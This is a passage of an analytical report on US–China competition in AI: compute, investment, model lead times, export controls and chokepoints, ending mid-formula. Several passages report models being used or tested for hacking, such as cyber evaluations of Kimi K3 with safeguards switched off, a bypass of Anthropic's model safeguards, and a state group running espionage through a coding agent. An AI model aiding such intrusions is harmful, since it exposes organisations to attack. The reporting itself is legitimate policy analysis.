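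Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and models from American developers drew 33 per cent. But OpenRouter attracts programmers who shop around for cheap models, and its figures exclude traffic that goes straight to ChatGPT or to a company's own servers. Revenue better indicates who can pay for the next generation of models. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

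Private investment is even more lopsided. In 2025 investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States and $12.4 billion into those in China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This 23-to-1 ratio exaggerates the difference, because the Chinese state also finances AI through public funds, which these figures exclude, and big companies in both countries pay for much of their AI out of profits. The US lead in companies' spending on data centres in 2025 was smaller, at about ten to one, according to an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group quoted in BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026).

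Researchers are spread more evenly across countries than money is. Of the researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022, 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Nearly half had taken their first degree in China. The American position therefore depends on immigration and on researchers staying. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

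### Why so few firms can compete

Training is a fixed cost: a developer pays it once, whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Let *M* be what all customers together pay for AI in a year, minus the cost of serving them, and *F* what one developer must spend on training and research that year to stay at the frontier. The number of developers that can cover their costs is then at most

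*N* = *M* / *F*

With invented figures of $60 billion for *M* and $10 billion for *F*, the market has room for six developers. If *M* doubles over the next year and *F* triples, it has room for four. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so customers' spending has to grow at the same rate to keep the number of developers steady. Investors can keep more developers going for a while by covering their losses. Followers can also spend less if they only copy last year's model.

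Scarce chips favour firms that are already large. Demand still exceeds supply, and a buyer that orders years ahead and pays in advance is a safer customer for Nvidia or TSMC than a newcomer. Epoch AI notes, based on Nvidia's disclosures, that the company's four or five largest customers have brought in about half its data-centre revenue since 2024. A holder also has to keep buying chips to maintain its share. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country with 10 per cent of the total would fall to about 3 per cent if it added nothing for a year.

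The cloud companies also finance the developers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The developers spend much of what they raise on renting servers from these same companies. These arrangements give a young developer both capital and chips, but they also leave the firms less independent of one another than their number suggests. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic in models, owns part of it and supplies much of its compute.

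### What could spread AI power or concentrate it further

Many governments are trying to reduce their dependence on these few suppliers through "sovereign AI", a country's ability to run the AI it depends on, and in the strongest sense to build it, without foreign permission. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) launched in April 2026, now covers 184 government-backed projects outside the United States and China. It states that those two countries have 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, a figure from Epoch's 2025 data. The newer customs figures put their joint share at about 82 per cent.

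Sovereign AI projects remain small but have spread to 67 countries, 40 per cent of which have only one, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The ten biggest spenders account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals may overstate spending because they combine announced plans with money that governments have actually spent. About half of the projects involve an American company, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of infrastructure projects. A national data centre can end a ministry's reliance on a foreign cloud provider, but the country still has to buy foreign chips.

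More countries are also training models from scratch, which now accounts for about 40 per cent of the model projects. Two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights, whereas Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, adapted the Swiss model Apertus to translate confidential documents, which it does better than one of Meta's models. But none of them puts its government among the leaders. On present evidence, sovereign AI spreads the ability to use AI independently much faster than the ability to build the best models.

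A financial bust could have a bigger effect. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most frontier developers carry more debt relative to their income than companies in almost any other industry would tolerate. If investors stopped funding them, developers with no other business would have to shrink, close or sell themselves, probably to cloud companies that earn their profits from search, advertising, shopping or office software. That would increase concentration among firms but might reduce it among countries, because American private investors fund so much of the current expansion, while Chinese state funds and Gulf rulers could keep spending. China would still need a source of chips. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

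A bust would also leave behind data centres that someone could buy cheaply. Global Crossing, an American-run company that had laid fibre-optic cable around the world during the internet boom, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $22 billion of assets on its books. Less than two years later, a company owned by the Singaporean state bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million. The buyer's original partner, a Hong Kong conglomerate, had withdrawn from the bid when American officials objected on national security grounds. The American government would probably examine a sale of AI data centres at least as closely.

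## Technological lead: how far ahead the leaders are and how rivals catch up

Owning most of the world's compute makes the United States dominant only if its AI also stays ahead, which is the third premise of the thesis. A lead is the time the follower still needs to catch up, so nobody can observe it today. Analysts estimate it by working out how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same speed. If the follower improves more slowly, the backward-looking gap understates the lead.

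### Calculating the lag

Benchmarks are standard tests for AI models. A single benchmark soon becomes useless for comparison because the best models all get nearly full marks, so the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several, then gives every model one score. It sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from 2025, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

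The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. A rival that is *G* points behind therefore trails by roughly

*L* = *G* / 14 years

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has the highest score of any Chinese model and of any open-weight model, at 157.3. The difference of 16.7 points corresponds to a lag of about 14 months.

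That estimate of the lag is too long because it compares a model from July with one from November. Moonshot has since published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as People's Daily reported in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Fable 5.2 was also six points above the trend line, so the American frontier had been rising faster than the formula assumes. A better method is to find when an American model first passed Kimi K3's score of 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did so on 5 March 2026, a little over four months before Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. This figure is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of just under three months to just over seven.

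The gap also changes a good deal within a year:

| Date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | 147.5 (o3-pro) | 144.8 (Qwen3) | 2.7 |
| Late January 2026 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 148.2 (Kimi K2.5) | 6.9 |
| Late April 2026 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 151.0 (Kimi K2.6) | 10.7 |
| Mid-July 2026 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 157.3 (Kimi K3) | 5.2 |

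In *Are open models catching up*, the research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead, then rivals close the gap by reverse-engineering the advance and training on the leader's outputs. The measured gap is therefore small just after a big Chinese release and large just after a big American one.

Averages over several years are more reliable than single comparisons. Since 2023, every model at the frontier has been American, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, according to Epoch AI. The United States stayed ahead because American companies kept overtaking one another, and no single company's lead was as secure. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead, also OpenAI's, lasted little more than three months, by Epoch AI's calculation.

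A leader could in principle stay seven months ahead for decades, but it would have each new capability to itself for only seven months. The dominance thesis holds only if the leader does something decisive within that time or widens its lead.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of the lead range from two to ten months. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, puts the best of them two to five months behind closed ones, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. The model also did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's own report had suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling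 behind in the AI race*.

Estimates of the lag differ partly because some benchmarks publish their questions and others keep them secret. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Developers can train their models towards public questions, which can also end up in the training text by accident. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. If so, its index understates their lag.

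The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models lagged by four months on the general index in early 2026, by about seven months at working out furniture assembly from photographs, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

A lead expressed in months is more informative than one expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent, from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) later put it at around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". Such a gap could represent a few weeks of progress on a test where scores are rising fast, or a year on one where they have nearly stopped. The gap can also be much larger on harder tests. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, gives coding agents 60 tasks that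 require a senior engineer's judgement. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6 per cent. However, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1 per cent, so an American company trails Anthropic on this test by about as much as Moonshot does.

### Testing Kimi K3

Moonshot admitted in *Kimi K3*, its announcement of the model, that Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though by Moonshot's own figures it beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. A week later, two government bodies, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model's ability to break into computers, which is more relevant to power between states than Moonshot's benchmark results.

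The first test used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for intermediate stages, such as triggering a crash or gaining the ability to read and change memory. The last and most serious stage is running code of the attacker's choice, which can give control of the target.

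Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten.

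The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users of those models would get less help with an attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting an attack. Its place on the evaluators' chart of overall cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-defended real one, since it had no defenders, did not penalise the attacker for setting off alarms, and contained a route its designers had deliberately included.

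Two months before Kimi K3's release, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted that remark with Kimi K3's strong general scores as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink. The government test supports Amodei more than this contrast suggests, because Kimi K3 was much further behind in cyberattacks than in general ability. Closed models have since improved too, and OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the newer model of that name scores 100 per cent on ExploitBench.

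Followers have nonetheless gained ground in cyber capabilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A model that lags the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

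### How followers catch up

The cheapest way to catch up is to read what others publish. A leader funds many failed ideas before it finds one that works, and a follower can start from the one that worked. Moonshot released a technical report and key training software along with Kimi K3's weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

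Open weights save even more work, because a follower can start with a finished model and train it further. American companies do this too. Graylin recounts how Cursor, which makes coding tools, presented an advanced model as its own when it was adapted from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Rivals can't copy a closed model directly, but they can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had about five weeks, enough to improve the later stages of training but probably not to build the whole model. Distillation is also limited to the answers the original model gives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks.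 That would make sense if Claude refused to write them, but nobody has shown that this happened.

Better algorithms let a follower get the same result from fewer chips. Moonshot says it raised computing efficiency by 250 per cent, or to three and a half times what it was. Suppose the leader used *R* times as much compute for its current model as the follower can now afford. If the follower's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor *a* each year, the follower needs

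*t* = log *R* / log(*g* × *a*) years

If *g* and *a* are both 3, a developer with a hypothetical tenfold handicap would need about 13 months to catch up. Chinese developers have usually needed less, probably because they also copy and because American companies spend much of their extra compute on serving customers and on experiments.

Companies can also hire people who know what the papers leave out. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2025 to lead research on its AI models. Theft is another route. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China. Stealing a leading model's weights would close the gap in a day, but the gap would reopen with the leader's next model unless the thief could steal that one too. Weights can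 also leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did in 2023, within about a week of their release to approved researchers.

Smuggled chips are different from all these routes because they supply the physical resource that a follower can't copy.

### What is hard to copy

The leaders' advantage is clearest in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as two of its Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company short of compute may be unable to serve the customers it attracts. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing a model's weights eases this shortage, because other companies then supply the computing power.

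A developer that publishes its models learns less about how people use them, though. A company that runs its own model can see which tasks users bring to it and where it fails, and can use that to decide what to train next. Moonshot can't see what people do with downloaded copies of its models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up".

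Much of the knowledge needed to train AI models never appears in a paper. Engineers learn mostly through practice how to choose and clean data and how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks. Researchers also rarely publish failed experiments, so rivals may repeat some of them.

### Whether the lead will shrink or grow

Graylin makes the best case that the lead will shrink. By his figures, it fell from over a year to a few months while Washington was tightening its controls on chip exports, which suggests that denying rivals compute does not preserve a lead. Leaked software and people who change jobs also help rivals catch up, and the American nuclear monopoly did not last either. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Google employee's memo, leaked in 2023, which similarly argued that the big developers had "no moat" to keep competitors out. Matching an older model also takes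 less hardware over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

The strongest argument that the American lead will grow starts with compute, because the American share of new capacity is rising. AI that speeds up AI research would turn that advantage into faster progress. There may already be a sign of this, as the best American score rose from 158.6 in March 2026 to 174 in November, a rate of about 23 points a year. The best Chinese score rose by less than 13 in the year to July. At these rates, the gap would widen by ten points a year. Copying may also become harder. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

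Eight months is too short to establish a new trend, particularly as 174 was barely within the range expected from Epoch AI's old trend. The forecasting group Sentinel gives a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model will score at least 160 by March 2027. OpenAI passed that mark in April 2026, so the forecasters see roughly a one-in-four chance of a lag of more than ten months at that level. A lead of a few months to a year looks more likely than parity or a runaway lead.

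These comparisons cover only models that developers have released or let outsiders test. Anthropic and OpenAI also have models they have kept private, including those that found the weaknesses in internet cryptography, while Moonshot made Kimi K3's weights public within two weeks of announcing it. The American lead could therefore be longer than these comparisons show, although Chinese companies may also be holding models back.

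## Chokepoints and dependence: power from cutting others off

The fourth premise of the dominance thesis is that a leader can keep rivals from getting what they need to catch up, which would make a lead of a few months worth more. The political scientists Farrell and Newman set out the standard theory of this power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). A year earlier, the United States had reimposed sanctions on Iran that also threatened foreign companies, including some with no presence in America.

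### How a hub gives a state power

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected globalisation to produce many centres of influence and to become less lopsided over time. Farrell and Newman argue that it does the opposite, because economic networks grow unevenly. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that many others already use. In the simplest model, the chance that a newcomer picks node *i* is that node's share of all existing ties:

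*P*(*i*) = *k*ᵢ / (*k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ)

where *k* is a node's number of ties. A node with 60 of 100 ties has a 60 per cent chance of gaining the next one, and each gain improves its chances again. A few nodes become hubs, and leaving a hub is costly unless everyone you deal with leaves too.

SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, grew in this way. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by the bank now called Citibank. They wanted cheaper and safer messages and were not thinking about foreign policy. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did.

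Governments can watch what passes through such a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every inmate. They can also shut others out, which is the chokepoint effect. The US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorists' money after September 2001, and in 2012 the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks under sanctions.

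Only some states can use hubs in either way. The network must have few hubs, and bypassing them must be very expensive. The state needs legal or physical control over a hub, and laws and agencies that let it give the owners orders. If the hubs lie in several countries, their governments have to act together. Applying these tests in 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic without anyone's consent, but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

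Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hubs are a few companies' models and the cloud services that run them. The companies that control these hubs can already watch what users do through them. In September 2025 Anthropic, an American company, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. The group had handed the agent 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, all of which passed through Anthropic's service.

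### American chips and China

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China, along with many of the machines for making them. The rules also applied to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so TSMC could not supply them from Taiwan. Other important machines came from the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington had to persuade both governments to introduce their own restrictions, which they did in 2023.

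Companies kept finding ways round the rules. Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links until officials restricted those too, in October 2023. From that November, companies headquartered in China needed licences wherever they took delivery, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration tried to regulate access worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Framework gave 18 close allies preferential treatment, nearly shut out countries under arms embargoes, and capped the computing power everyone else could import.

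The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, before most of it took effect. Chinese companies may then have bought Nvidia's best chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that the 2023 licence requirement had never lapsed.

Trump meanwhile announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

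The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. A data centre anywhere now needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, which should bring more of the region's compute under American ownership.

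China responded by smuggling chips, renting them and financing its own. It also began to refuse some chips that Washington still allowed it to buy. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Beijing apparently preferred to accept a shortage that would create customers for Huawei rather than keep depending on American chips.

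The United States used the chip controls to keep its lead as large as possible by denying China chips, without demanding that China change its behaviour. The controls have partly worked. China remains far behind in compute, but its models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average. Nobody knows how small the gap would have been without the controls, though Chinese developers would very likely have done at least as well with more chips.

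U.S. officials accepted that the controls would push China to make its own chips. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell explains that they were betting that self-improving AI was close and that whoever built it first would gain an overwhelming advantage. If so, it would hardly matter that China could make good chips ten years later. Farrell thought the bet was failing because such AI was not close, but progress since then makes the bet look better than it did in 2025. He has been right about another weakness in the strategy, that the United States is no longer the only country with chokepoints.

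### Chinese rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. China refines about 90 per cent of them, though they are not especially scarce. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Applicants had to describe their products and customers, so Chinese officials also learned who needed the metals and for what.

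The effects came within weeks. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had "cornered the market" and put the world in a "crunch". After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve licences faster, and the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software it had imposed weeks before.

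The next round was more directly about AI. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Ten days later, China said it would require licences for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. It would review case by case exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. On 30 October he met Xi in South Korea, and each side suspended its new rule for a year. Trump also halved one of his tariffs.

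China thus quickly got much of what it wanted. Unlike the American chip controls, its measures came with conditions the other side could meet to end them. They also hurt factories at once, whereas a chip shortage slows research over years. It helped that Trump wanted a trade deal and was facing higher prices at home.

Building an alternative supply of rare earths takes years. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, but the company's large new magnet factory is not due to open until 2028. Japan started earlier, after China held up rare-earth shipments to it in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan financed an Australian producer, recycled more and designed products that used less, but more than a decade later it still bought about 60 per cent of its rare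 earths from China, down from about 90.

On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of its October 2025 measures, but only until 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiate a lasting deal (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A separate suspension, of curbs on selling gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States, now runs to 27 January (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) reports that the controls, if they returned, could stop production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighters. The short extensions keep that threat close, but it has limits, since China extended the second suspension even though Washington introduced its rule on rented computing the same month.

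### The withdrawal of June 2026

The American government first cut foreigners off from a running AI model on 12 June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That day the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any foreign person, anywhere in the world, to access its Mythos and Fable models. This included foreigners working legally in the United States, among them Anthropic's own foreign staff. The reported reason was that someone had found a way past the models' safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

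Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Some businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task, usually with no right to compensation. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

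Lawyers had generally thought that a foreigner who used American software over the internet was not receiving an export. The letter stretched that doctrine and so created a legal means of shutting foreigners out of an online service, the institution that Farrell and Newman had found missing in 2019. It relied on powers that Congress had granted in 2018 and required no new law.

The directive got the safeguards repaired before foreigners used the model again, but it did little to keep such abilities from hostile states beyond delaying them by 19 days. Attackers can open accounts under false names, and two weeks after Fable's return Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The withdrawal may have hindered Moonshot slightly. If Moonshot distilled Fable 5, as the White House alleges, the withdrawal cut its access before the K3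 announcement from five weeks to less than three.

No foreign government had done anything to provoke the directive, and none could end it by making concessions. Friendly countries lost the most because they were the paying customers. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The June 2026 directive may have been an aberration, since the government reversed most of it within weeks, but Woodward and Rogoyski doubt it. An executive order of the same month created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release, and other leading developers have reportedly let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

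### Which countries rely on whose cloud

Most countries access advanced AI through somebody else's data centres. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) counts the availability zones, or groups of roughly one to three large data centres, of the three largest American cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and the three largest Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). As of October 2023, these companies had 316 zones in 37 countries and territories outside the United States and mainland China. The American companies owned 219 of them and the Chinese companies owned 97.

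Who owns a data center matters even when it is in the customer's own country. American law can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad, and China's intelligence law probably has a similar effect. Either government could also order its companies to stop serving a customer.

The researchers considered three explanations for why a country hosts more of one side's cloud. Trade might determine this, because cloud companies follow their customers. The great powers might push their own clouds and keep out their rival's. Or host governments might choose based on their own security. The researchers compared these explanations with a statistical model that uses the host's imports, security ties and past military disputes with the two powers to estimate the odds that a given zone is American.

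Countries that bought relatively more from America tended to have more American zones, as did America's formal allies. A past dispute with either power strongly reduced that power's share. The published coefficients imply that, in an otherwise average country, about 69 per cent of zones are American if it has had no dispute with either power, about 50 per cent if it has had one with the United States, and about 83 per cent if it has had one with China. Taiwan imports much more from China than from America, yet all its zones were American.

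Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that host governments have more say than the great powers. Countries that Beijing threatened have less Chinese cloud infrastructure, whereas they should have more if Beijing were successfully pushing its data centres on them. The conclusion is plausible but rests on few cases. When the researchers allowed for differences peculiar to each country, the effects kept the same direction but were no longer statistically significant. The situation has also changed since 2023, when all the zones in Malaysia and Thailand were Chinese. Amazon opened its own in Malaysia in 2024 and in Thailand in 2025.

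Governments can choose whose hub to use, but building their own has proved much harder. France started a "sovereign cloud" in 2009 and closed it in 2020 because it never attracted enough customers to get its costs as low as the big companies'.

### What other countries can do

A government can ask for guarantees. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies seek published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions and compensation, much as they negotiate security of supply for energy and weapons. Such guarantees cost little money, but the supplier may demand political concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus with American chips. The supplier's next administration may also decline to honor the guarantees.

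Running open-weight models domestically gives stronger protection, because a foreign government cannot switch off a model on a country's own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of enough computing for government and essential services at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs single-digit millions. Governments can afford to run even the largest open models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Big clusters cost $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so one installation would cost about $2–3 million, though a whole civil service would need many of them.

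Open models give a country only partial protection against being cut off. They still lag behind the best models, most of all in cyber capabilities, where a country under attack would most want the best. The chips are foreign, and the models usually are too. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones. In July 2026, Washington was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta joined a public statement defending open models while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and to practise switching to open models.

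Countries can also pool their money. The European Union wants to mobilise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre alone has some 550,000. Europe would still import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as America's. Members also have to agree on who builds what, which has slowed earlier joint projects such as the Gaia-X cloud.

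Britain has done most of what a single rich country can do to protect itself. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030, and its AI Security Institute can test frontier models. But its best public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users lost access to Anthropic's models in June along with everyone else.

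Hedging between the American and Chinese blocs is a cheaper way to limit dependence, but it works only while both permit it. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Three weeks later it became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan offers minerals and cheap electricity. It has signed a deal involving Nvidia for data centres worth up to $10 billion, and Chinese investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the State Department's warning that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while substantively engaging in rival initiatives. Competition between the blocs gives countries like Kazakhstan bargaining power, but each bloc has an incentive to remove that power by making them choose a side.

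### GPS, Galileo and the price of an alternative

The main objection to relying on chokepoints is that using one gives others a reason to build alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing long-distance radio. Satellite navigation is the closest modern parallel. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until May 2000, and could still deny it in a crisis afterwards. Europe responded by building Galileo, Russia by restoring GLONASS and China by building BeiDou, together spending tens of billions of dollars. The possibility of being cut off was enough to motivate Europe, even though the United States was an ally and never did it.

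The Galileo case also shows how slowly such power can fade. European governments approved the project in 2002, and it began service in December 2016. If AI matters as much as its developers believe, a country could lose a great deal in 14 years.

Frontier AI is also harder to duplicate, because the standard keeps rising. A satellite system accurate to within a few metres remains useful until the satellites wear out, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training one has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, while better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. At those rates, if a frontier training run costs $1 billion today, a run at the new frontier in two years would cost about $5.8 billion, while repeating today's model would cost $125 million. Staying level would cost about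 46 times as much as staying two years behind. Growth at the frontier may be slowing, which would reduce the ratio, but these figures leave out the research and failed experiments that a leader has to pay for.

Whether an alternative is worth its price depends on the danger it guards against. A country gains from one if

*p* × *L* > *K*

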